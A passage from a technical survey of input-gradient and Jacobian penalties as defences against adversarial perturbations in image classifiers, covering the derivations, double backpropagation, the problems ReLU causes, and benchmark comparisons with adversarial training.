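$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L.$$

The attacker wants to make $\delta^\top g$ as large as possible within the budget. Under the maximum norm, each input value can move by at most $\varepsilon$, so the best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where the gradient is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method makes this choice. Each value then adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, for a total of $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, or $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. With a Euclidean budget, the best change is along the gradient and adds $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$.

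Both results are cases of a general rule. The dual of a norm is the largest value that $\delta^\top g$ can take when $\delta$ has length 1 in that norm, and therefore

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_*.$$

Helland and VanHoudnos derive the gradient penalty from adversarial training this way in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*. The right-hand side is the penalised loss with $\lambda = \varepsilon$, so the attacker's budget would be the right weight for the penalty if the straight-line estimate were accurate.

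The choice of norm matters a lot for images. On CIFAR-10, two gradients can both have Euclidean length 1 when one is concentrated in a single input value and the other is spread evenly over all 3,072. A Euclidean penalty is the same for both, but their L1 norms are 1 and about 55. The L1 penalty is much larger for the spread-out gradient because an attacker who can change every pixel a little gains much more from it.

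Many versions of the penalty square the norm. Finlay and Oberman show that this corresponds to a different attacker, who can make a change of any length $r$ but has $r^2/2\delta$ subtracted from the gain in loss, where $\delta$ is now a fixed number. If the loss is linear, this attacker's net gain is $r\lVert g\rVert_* - r^2/2\delta$, which is largest at $r = \delta\lVert g\rVert_*$, where it equals $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert g\rVert_*^2$. The attacker makes larger changes where the loss is steeper, so a squared penalty concentrates on the steepest images. If the loss also curves upwards, with a maximum curvature of $C$, the factor $\delta$ becomes $\delta/(1-\delta C)$, which is ten times as large when $\delta C = 0.9$.

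### Double backpropagation

To train with the penalty, one needs its derivative with respect to every parameter of the network. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so this means differentiating twice. Drucker and Le Cun's method for doing so, double backpropagation, takes four passes through the network:

1. A forward pass computes the output of each layer and the loss.
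2. A backward pass carries the derivative of the loss from the last layer to the input. This gives the input gradient, and its norm gives the penalty.
3. A third pass differentiates the penalty through the calculations of step 2, in reverse order. It therefore runs from the input to the last layer.
4. A fourth pass continues through the calculations of step 1, from the last layer to the first. The derivatives for the parameters come from the last two passes together.

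Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made up of the original forward and backward passes. The fourth pass is necessary because a parameter affects the input gradient in two ways. Take a tiny network $f(x) = w_2\,\phi(w_1x)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Its slope is $w_1w_2\,\phi'(w_1x)$, and the derivative of that slope with respect to $w_1$ is

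$$w_2\,\phi'(w_1x) + w_1w_2\,x\,\phi''(w_1x).$$

The first term appears because $w_1$ multiplies the slope directly, and the second because $w_1$ also changes the unit's input, which changes the slope of the activation function.

Etmann counted the operations that take the most computation, in which a layer's weights act on a signal going forwards or backwards. The table applies these formulas to a 50-layer network.

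| Training objective | Operations for $L$ layers and $C$ classes | 50 layers, 10 classes | 50 layers, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | $2L-1$ | 99 | 99 |
| Loss and loss-gradient penalty | $4L-1$ | 199 | 199 |
| Loss and full Jacobian penalty | $2L-1+C(3L-1)$ | 1,589 | 149,099 |

In practice, training with the loss-gradient penalty is slightly slower than the table suggests. On the same eight graphics cards, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 0.75 seconds per batch for ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 for adversarial training with a three-step attack.

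The Jacobian penalty takes much more computation because each class score needs its own backward pass. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) use a standard shortcut in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They draw a random vector $u$ with one entry per class and compute $J^\top u$ in a single backward pass. The squared length of the result is, on average, the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries, so a few draws can replace a thousand backward passes.

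*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalises the slope of each layer separately, which requires only the forward pass and so avoids differentiating twice. The experiments used small networks and random corruptions of the data, so they don't show whether this penalty helps against adversarial attacks.

Another way to avoid double backpropagation is to measure the slope with a short step. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, compute the input gradient, move the image a small distance $\phi$ in the direction that the penalty implies, and compute the ordinary parameter gradient again at the new image. The difference between the two parameter gradients, divided by $\phi$, approximates the derivative of the penalty. For an L1 penalty, the new image is exactly the fast gradient sign example. The complete update is then

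$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_\theta L(x) + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_\theta L(x+\phi\,\mathrm{sign}(g)).$$

With $\lambda = \phi$, the network trains only on attacked images. With $\lambda = \phi/2$, the update is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' early form of adversarial training, which weighted clean and attacked images equally. One-step adversarial training and an L1 gradient penalty are therefore nearly the same method unless the step is long enough for the loss to curve along it.

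Finlay and Oberman used a similar finite step on ImageNet, where they found double backpropagation too slow. Training with their penalty took only 50% longer than ordinary training.

### Which directions each penalty smooths

The loss is a single number, so at any image it has one direction of steepest increase. To first order, moving at right angles to that direction doesn't change the loss. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore flattens the loss along one direction per image, the direction a small attack would take. This direction differs between images and changes during training.

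A Jacobian penalty covers more directions because it includes every class score. The usual version is the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries. If we move the image a short distance in a random direction, the average squared change in the scores is proportional to this sum. This penalty smooths in all directions, as weak Gaussian noise does, because it weights every direction equally.

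A network's loss gradient can be small even when its Jacobian is large. Suppose there are three classes, the network gives the correct one a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, and the gradients of the three scores have length 10 and are at right angles to each other. The loss gradient is the sum of the score gradients weighted by the prediction errors, $-0.02$, $0.01$ and $0.01$, so its length is only 0.24. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 17.3 and would stay the same if the network became more confident without its scores becoming steeper. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) similarly penalises the gradient of each output separately, but with the L1 norm.

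Some Jacobian penalties do target the worst direction. Helland and VanHoudnos analysed TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the predictions for a clean image and for an attacked version of it. For small budgets, they showed that its penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lVert F^{1/2}J\rVert^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $F$ weights the outputs by their effect on the predicted probabilities. The norm here is the largest output change that any input change of length 1 can produce. With a Euclidean budget, this amounts to penalising the largest eigenvalue, as in virtual adversarial training, whereas the Frobenius norm adds up all of them.

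Curvature penalties measure how quickly the gradient changes. One method computes the input gradient at the image and again a short step away, then penalises the difference. If the step follows the gradient, this reduces curvature along the likely path of an attack. If the steps are random, it reduces curvature in all directions. Terminology varies, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses "explicit curvature regularization" for a squared penalty on input gradients, which contains only first derivatives. That gradient penalty can leave a network flat at an image but steep nearby.

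### Why a small gradient underestimates the attack

The straight-line estimate can fail badly, as it does for a classifier with two classes and one linear score. The score is $s = kD$, where $D$ is the distance from the boundary on the correct side and $k$ is the length of the weight vector. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and the length of its gradient is $k/(1+e^{s})$.

With $k = 10$ and $D = 0.5$, the score is 5. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%, the loss is 0.007 and the gradient has a length of 0.067. For an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.6, the straight-line estimate of the loss is $0.007 + 0.6 \times 0.067$, or about 0.05. But a step of 0.6 moves the input across the boundary and changes the score to $-1$, where the loss is 1.31.

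To make the penalised loss equal to the true attacked loss at this point, the penalty needs a weight of about 19.5 instead of 0.6, which is about 33 times larger. That weight is then far too large at points near the boundary:

| Distance from boundary | Clean loss | Gradient length | True loss after the attack | Penalised loss, $\lambda = 0.6$ | Penalised loss, $\lambda = 19.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
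| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.067 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.05 | 0.33 | 9.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.69 | 5.01 | 1.93 | 52.8 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 3.69 | 98.2 |

At the boundary, the penalty is about 140 times the clean loss, so training mostly reduces the gradient there, which it can do by making $k$ smaller. At points with a score above about 1.28, a larger $k$ shrinks the gradient instead, because it makes the classifier more confident. But this effect is weak. At $k = 10$, reducing $k$ slightly lowers the penalty at one point on the boundary by as much as it raises the penalty at 19 points combined that are 0.5 away from the boundary.

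The straight-line estimate is much more accurate when $k$ is small. With $k = 1$, the clean loss at a distance of 0.5 is 0.47 and the attacked loss is 0.74, and a penalty weight of 1.2 times the budget is enough to raise the first to the second. The factor of 33 is therefore specific to a steep, confident classifier, and a network that has become less steep during training needs a much smaller factor. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with a penalty weight, relative to the clean loss, of 1.5 times the first-order value.

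Shrinking $k$ makes the classifier less confident, so at $k = 1$ the point at 0.5 gets a probability of 62%. The boundary doesn't move, so clean and robust accuracy stay the same in this example. With several features, however, the penalty also affects which ones the classifier uses. In the earlier two-feature example, the class means are five times further apart on the broad feature than on the fine one, so the classifier needs a slope five times as steep on the fine feature to separate the classes equally widely. A strong gradient penalty therefore keeps the classifier from using the fine feature, even though it is the more accurate of the two.

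The penalty also acts on images that the network misclassifies, where the loss gradient tends to be large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that nearly all input gradients on misclassified images were large in their adversarially trained network, while many were small in their network trained with a gradient penalty. Flattening the loss around these images does not improve robust accuracy, because they already count as errors.

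### Flat at the training images, steep nearby

A network can also lower the loss-gradient penalty without becoming more robust. If we double $k$ from 10 to 20 in the logistic example, the gradient at a distance of 0.5 falls from 0.067 to 0.0009, but the boundary doesn't move and the loss after the attack rises from 1.31 to 2.13. The gradient falls because the classifier is saturated, meaning that its predicted probability is so close to 1 that small changes in the input barely change the loss. In a linear classifier, points near the boundary limit this effect because a large $k$ raises the penalty at those points. A deep network can be saturated around most of its training images and steep elsewhere.

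Saturation also occurs in networks trained without any penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with ten steps of projected gradient descent, and the attack failed on only 0.25% of the images. For those images, the absolute values of the input gradient summed to 0.03 on average, compared with 3,021 for the others. AutoAttack fooled the network on all the images where the first attack had failed.

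*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes a more extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. On two data sets, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The fast gradient sign method then returned the original images unchanged. Adversarial examples made with the same attack on a different network still fooled the distilled networks. In the same experiments, networks trained with a gradient penalty did not saturate, and they kept small but non-zero probabilities for the wrong classes.

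Finlay and Oberman give a condition that shows what a small gradient leaves out. Let $\ell$ be the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so that $\ell$ is negative when the classifier is right. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the straight-line estimate can fall short of the true value of $\ell$ within the budget. No attack within the budget can succeed if

$$\frac{-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x)\rVert_*} > \varepsilon.$$

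Dividing all the scores by 10 makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it also divides $\ell$ and $\omega$ by 10, so the condition is no easier to meet. A robust network needs both the gradient and $\omega$ to be small relative to the correct class's lead over the wrong classes. The penalty reduces the gradient directly but constrains $\omega$ only indirectly, if at all.

The problem is especially clear in ReLU networks, which divide the input space into many flat-sided cells. Within each cell, every score is a linear function of the input. The Jacobian at a training image describes only the cell that contains the image, but an attack may cross many cells. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a related training method that expands the network locally within one cell. Projected gradient descent, by contrast,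 can follow the loss from cell to cell.

### Why ReLU makes the penalty hard to minimise

ReLU networks also make the penalty hard to train. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. When a change in the parameters switches a unit on or off for some image, the network's slope at that image can jump, and the penalty jumps with it.

Ordinary training of ReLU networks has a milder version of this problem. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) points out that these networks' parameter gradients are discontinuous where units switch on or off, which violates the assumptions of standard theories of training. Ordinary training still works well, and its loss is continuous, but adding a gradient penalty makes the training objective itself discontinuous.

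Etmann argued that the jumps in the penalty matter little in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch of images and the jumps occur in different places for each image. In a test with a small network fitted to a sine curve, averaging over 256 points made the penalty look almost smooth as a function of a single parameter.

But averaging over inputs doesn't correct the derivatives that backpropagation computes. Consider a unit with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)$ and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its squared slope is 1 for inputs above $c$ and 0 for inputs below, so the average penalty is $1-c$, whose derivative with respect to $c$ is $-1$. For each input, however, the penalty is constant in $c$ except for a jump at $c=x$, so backpropagation gives a derivative of zero. The average of these derivatives is also zero, so the penalty doesn't change $c$ during training.

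In a full network, the loss-gradient penalty does give non-zero derivatives for such parameters, because they also affect the prediction errors, but these derivatives still omit the contribution from the jumps. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) identifies the same error in networks that solve physics equations, whose training loss also contains derivatives with respect to the input. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, solved the problem there.

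Smooth activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU are shaped like ReLU, but their slopes change gradually. The term with $\phi''$ in the double backpropagation formula is therefore no longer zero, so the training gradient accounts for how the slopes change as units switch on or off. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with either function in an otherwise identical network, a strong gradient penalty went from almost useless to nearly as effective as adversarial training. Even with smooth functions, training collapsed unless they used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and started with a very low learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training.

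A finite step may reduce the problem in ReLU networks too. If the step is long enough to cross into other cells, the measured rise in loss also depends on their slopes. That could help explain how Finlay and Oberman got useful results with ReLU networks several years earlier.

### What happens when the Jacobian reaches zero

A continuous classifier whose Jacobian is zero everywhere gives every image the same scores, so perturbations cannot change its predictions, but it also cannot distinguish between classes. The penalty applies only at training images, so a network could in principle have a zero Jacobian at each of them and still label them all correctly. Its scores would have to stay constant around each image and change in the regions between them.

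In May 2026, Walker and colleagues showed that such plateaus conflict with weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small. Near an image $x$, one can write the scores of a ReLU network as $f(x) = J_x x + b_x$, where $b_x$ is an offset for each class. If $J_x$ is zero, the offsets alone must separate the correct class from the others. Weight decay limits their length to some value $B$, so the correct score can exceed a wrong one by at most $\sqrt{2}B$. To exceed it by a larger margin $\gamma$, the network needs a Jacobian in which the rows for the two classes differ by at least

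$$\frac{\gamma-\sqrt{2}B}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

The proof limits the margin but not the accuracy, since a classifier can be right by a very small margin. To connect the two, Walker and colleagues rely on the observation that classifiers with larger margins tend to perform better. They also trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images with adversarial training, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty. With a weak penalty, the Jacobians grew during training. Only a very strong penalty brought them to zero, and the network's performance then got much worse.

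## How much clean accuracy gradient penalties cost

A weak gradient penalty barely changes a network, and an extremely strong one leaves it unable to tell the classes apart. Researchers have been testing strengths between these extremes since 2017, with very different results. Early experiments suggested that penalties gave robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the attacks were weak. Under better attacks in 2019 and 2020, penalties looked much worse than adversarial training. In 2024 a penalised network came close to the robustness of an adversarially trained one on ImageNet, and it lost almost as much clean accuracy.

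### Early results with weak attacks

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many fonts) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). They penalized the squared Euclidean length of the loss gradient. They tested the networks mainly against one-step attacks, including transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples for one network and tries them on another.

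The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples transferred from other networks well, and when the perturbations were large they usually did better than networks trained on one-step attacks. The penalised networks were much more vulnerable to examples computed on the network under attack. Projected gradient descent or AutoAttack would probably have lowered their robust accuracy further.

Ross and Doshi-Velez give no table of clean accuracy, but they selected the penalty weight in a way that kept the loss small. They considered only weights that preserved at least 97% of the normal accuracy on held-out images, then chose the one that worked best against transferred attacks. When they tried much larger weights on SVHN, the networks learned more slowly, and the most heavily penalised ones were no more accurate on clean images than on attacked ones.

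They also asked 11 people to label images that an attack had changed until the network gave them a chosen wrong label. For penalised MNIST networks, people agreed with the wrong label 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ordinary networks. The attack had no tight limit on how much it could change an image, so it could make one digit look like another, even to a person. Some of the penalised networks' errors were therefore reasonable, although the study was too small to be conclusive.

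In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalised the Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian. They first trained each network normally, then added the penalty, because using it from the start gave slightly lower accuracy. Their main attack was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The table shows how the penalty weight affected a CIFAR-10 network. The last column is the average length of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the length of the image.

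| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 89.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 89.2% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 87.8% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 86.3% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 4.6% |

Up to a weight of 0.5, the penalty nearly tripled the distance and even raised clean accuracy a little. Going from 2 to 5 cost almost five points of clean accuracy and made the network slightly easier to attack. A lower bound that Jakubovitz and Giryes derived from the straight-line approximation suggests why. To that approximation, the shortest successful change has a length of at least

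$$\frac{\min_{k \neq y}\,(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert J\rVert_F},$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The penalty shrinks the Jacobian in the denominator, but it also tends to shrink the correct class's lead in the numerator. On MNIST the penalty made the Jacobian's norm more than four times smaller, yet the distance to the nearest error grew by only two thirds. Much of the flattening must have gone into smaller leads. Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.1% to 98.4%.

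On CIFAR-100, a penalty on the loss gradient raised clean accuracy from 59.6% to 62.6% but hardly increased the distance to an error. The Jacobian penalty more than doubled that distance but slightly lowered clean accuracy, to 59.2%.

These distances overstate robustness by later standards. DeepFool finds an error near each image but not necessarily the nearest one, and the average distance can rise while many images still have errors very close by. Jakubovitz and Giryes concluded that their penalty generally beat adversarial training, but their version of adversarial training increased the CIFAR-10 distance only from 1.21% to 1.23%, so it was a poor substitute for the multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues.

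### Better attacks in 2019

By 2019, researchers were suspicious of any defence that relied on small gradients, because Athalye and colleagues had shown that such defences often only masked the gradients. Finlay and Oberman therefore attacked each network in four ways and counted the most successful attack on each image. The four included projected gradient descent and the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. The evaluation was careful for its time, though less standardised than AutoAttack.

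The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a penalty on the squared L1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the right norm for an attacker whose perturbations are bounded in the maximum norm. The robust accuracies were measured on 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
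|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalty's clear advantage over adversarial training was speed. The stronger penalty had seven points more clean accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, but adversarial training at the smaller budget of 2/255 beat it in all three accuracy columns. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points of robust accuracy, which is the gap at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and the network trained at 2/255. The stronger penalty trailed the most robust network by almost 13 points.

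For attacks with a Euclidean budget, the penalty was instead on the gradient's squared Euclidean length. With a penalty weight of 0.1, clean accuracy was 92.0% and the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.63. With a weight of 1, the distance rose to 0.81, greater than for either adversarially trained network, but clean accuracy fell to 79.7%. The comparison is unfair to the adversarially trained networks because they had trained on maximum-norm attacks.

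On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes. The same Euclidean penalty with a weight of 1 modestly lowered clean top-5 accuracy, from 93.1% to 89.7%. Under attack, top-5 accuracy was 47.2% for changes of size 2/255 but only 4.1% for changes of size 8/255, so the penalty gave useful protection only against very small changes.

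### Penalties and adversarial training side by side

A year later, Yang and colleagues trained the same networks with several methods, including Finlay and Oberman's penalty. They tested the networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent and with a stronger attack that takes 20 steps for each possible wrong class. They limited the maximum norm of the perturbations to 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, and 0.1 for MNIST. Restricted ImageNet sorts a subset of ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and the versions used here were only 64 pixels wide.

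| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Ten-step attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.9% | – | 1.1% |
| SVHN | Gradient penalty | 87.8% | – | 14.6% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 92.5% | – | 49.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
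| Restricted ImageNet | Gradient penalty | 88.5% | 62.1% | 60.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| MNIST, smaller network | Ordinary | 99.2% | 59.8% | 47.3% |
| MNIST, smaller network | Gradient penalty | 99.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| MNIST, smaller network | Adversarial | 99.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, while adversarial training lowered it by ten and gave twice the robust accuracy. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by five points on Restricted ImageNet and did not lower it on MNIST. Those two tasks were easier to defend because the perturbation budget was little more than one brightness level out of 255 on Restricted ImageNet and a third of the usual 0.3 on MNIST. Adversarial training was still more robust than the penalty on all four data sets and had at least as high clean accuracy.

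The penalty did much worse here than in Finlay and Oberman's own CIFAR-10 experiments, probably in large part because of the choice of norm. Yang and colleagues penalised the gradient's squared Euclidean length but attacked in the maximum norm. Against such attacks, a Euclidean penalty puts too little weight on gradients spread thinly over many pixels. Yang and colleagues' clean accuracy of 80.7% is close to the 79.7% that Finlay and Oberman got with their stronger Euclidean penalty, whereas Finlay and Oberman's L1 penalty kept 91.0%.

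The gap between training and test accuracy that Yang and colleagues report implies that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the ten-step attack on 93% of its training images, but this robustness didn't generalise well to new images. The penalised network withstood the attack on only 25% of its training images, and it labelled just 94.9% of them correctly without any attack. The penalty was therefore strong enough to interfere with learning the labels, but it didn't make the network robust even on the images used to train it.

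A lack of smoothness, as Yang and colleagues measured it, can't fully explain this failure. They searched around each test image for the change that moved the network's outputs the most relative to the size of the change, so a lower ratio means a smoother network. On CIFAR-10 the ratio averaged 426 for the ordinary network, 28.5 for the penalised one and 26.2 for the adversarially trained one. The penalised network was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one but only half as robust. Even when the ratio is low, a small change to the image can alter the prediction if the correct class has only a small lead.

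Yang and colleagues also tested locally linear regularisation, which searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the loss differs most from its straight-line estimate, then penalises both that difference and the slope towards the point. On CIFAR-10 it kept 91.4% clean accuracy, almost 11 points more than the gradient penalty, and its robust accuracy under the ten-step attack was slightly higher, at 22.1%. The stronger attack reduced its robust accuracy to 14.6%, below the gradient penalty's 19.2%, so the method gave less protection than it appeared to under the ten-step attack.

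### Nearly equal results on ImageNet

In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a gradient penalty on a Swin transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares patches within small windows. They took a network that others had trained normally and trained it for 100 more passes through ImageNet with an L1 penalty on the loss gradient. For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially with a three-step attack at 4/255. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at three budgets.

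| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the standard budget of 4/255, the penalised network had 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. This result shows that gradient penalties are not far inferior to adversarial training for at least one modern network, contrary to what researchers had believed. The penalty still lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training, and both networks failed on more than 40% of images under attack.

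Gradient masking has misled earlier evaluations, so the checks matter as much as the result. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components, the attack succeeded on only 0.02% more images. Further attacks with other losses added 0.08%. The penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained network, but only 54% when the same 100-step attack targeted it directly. If gradient masking had weakened the direct attack, the transferred examples might well have worked better. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

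A heavier penalty increased robustness but made the trade-off with clean accuracy worse. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering that of the ordinary loss from 0.8 to 0.6 increased robust accuracy by 0.9 points to 52.5% and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points to 76.2%. That network was worse than the adversarially trained one on both measures, so strengthening the penalty alone could not close the remaining gap.

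#### The activation function

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the earlier disappointing results to ReLU, which makes the penalty hard to minimise. They made copies of an ordinary ResNet-50 with different activation functions and briefly retrained each copy to recover from the change. They then trained all the copies with the same recipe, using either the penalty or adversarial training.

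| Activation function | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack at 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With ReLU, the gradient penalty severely lowered clean accuracy without making the network robust. Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised clean accuracy by 43 points and robust accuracy by 23, but the same change had little effect on adversarial training. A very large drop in clean accuracy can therefore result from a training failure rather than from robustness itself.

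Even the successful ResNets scored around 15 points below the 76.4% clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of this loss comes from the shortened training recipe, since a publicly available ResNet-50 that other researchers trained adversarially has 64.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy. The Swin transformer lost less than half as much, which suggests that the network and the training recipe affect the loss at least as much as the choice between a penalty and adversarial training.

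The team also ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 89.4% to 77.7% and gave 39.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training gave 42.1% robust accuracy but only 69.8% clean accuracy. The penalty's eight-point lead on clean images is over an unusually poor adversarially trained network. Yang and colleagues' larger adversarially trained network had 83.5% clean accuracy and about the same robust accuracy under their stronger attack.

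#### The remaining gap

At the clean images, the two Swin transformers had similar average curvature and the same average Euclidean length of the input gradient, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. But along the path of a five-step attack, the gradient, curvature and loss all grew faster in the penalised network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network had overfitted to the clean images.

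Measuring the slope exactly also avoided a failure of one-step adversarial training, which is closely related to the L1 penalty. On the Swin transformer, one-step training eventually collapsed. After 57 passes through the data, the network had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack it had trained on but less than 10% under a 100-step attack. The penalised network never developed this weakness. Just before the collapse, its accuracy under a ten-step attack was also 0.8 points higher than that of the one-step network.

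Penalising the gradient at altered images as well had only small effects. Ten further passes with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 4/255$ raised the penalised network's robust accuracy by 0.4 points and left clean accuracy practically unchanged. Adding the penalty at attacked images to the adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 76.6%.

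A final variant penalised the gradient's direction rather than its size. In robust networks, the class scores respond most strongly to pixels along the edges of objects, which is usually not the case in ordinary networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to match the gradients of its class scores to the edges in the image. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy, even though the method neither attacks the network nor directly limits its slopes. Its clean accuracy was 76.8%. The ordinary gradient penalty gave higher clean accuracy and 51.6% robust accuracy.

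### Mild penalties since 2025

More recent experiments have mostly used penalties to improve accuracy on new data, with some robustness as a bonus. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, compared four Jacobian penalties on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their own penalises only the class scores' response to the input value that affects them most. They find this value using random combinations of the Jacobian's entries, without computing the whole matrix.

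On CIFAR-100, the unpenalised network had 75.5% clean accuracy. Three established Jacobian penalties gave 75.7% or 75.8%, gains no larger than the variation between training runs. Tsyganov and colleagues report that their own penalty improved clean accuracy on both data sets. It also raised accuracy under two-step projected gradient descent from 11.7% to 14.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.2% to 23.4% on TinyImageNet.

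An attack with only two steps is weak, yet the networks still failed on more than three quarters of the images. AutoAttack would probably lower their accuracy much further. Whether the usual Frobenius penalty helped also depended on the attack. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy under the two-step attack from 11.7% to 13.3% but lowered it under the one-step attack from 24.4% to 23.5%.

In June 2026 Martnishn reported a similar benefit for clean accuracy from penalising the slope of each layer. The experiments used 960 training runs of small fully connected networks on eight data sets of images, text, tables and heart signals. On the data sets without added noise or other complications, average accuracy was 77.39% without a penalty, 77.41% with a penalty on the input gradient and 77.61% with the layer-wise penalty. The layer-wise penalty helped most when data were scarce. It beat the average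 of the alternatives by 1.3 points on 3,500 MNIST images, many of them mislabelled, but by less than 0.1 points on 87,553 heartbeats. Martnishn used the same small penalty weight throughout and did not test adversarial attacks.

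## Smoothing only some directions, some inputs or denoised images

Isotropic noise smooths a classifier equally in every direction and around every image. If this noise lowers clean accuracy by hiding features the classifier needs, more selective smoothing should lower accuracy less. Researchers have tested this by adding noise only in chosen directions, choosing a noise level for each image, and removing the added noise before classification.

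### Which directions to smooth

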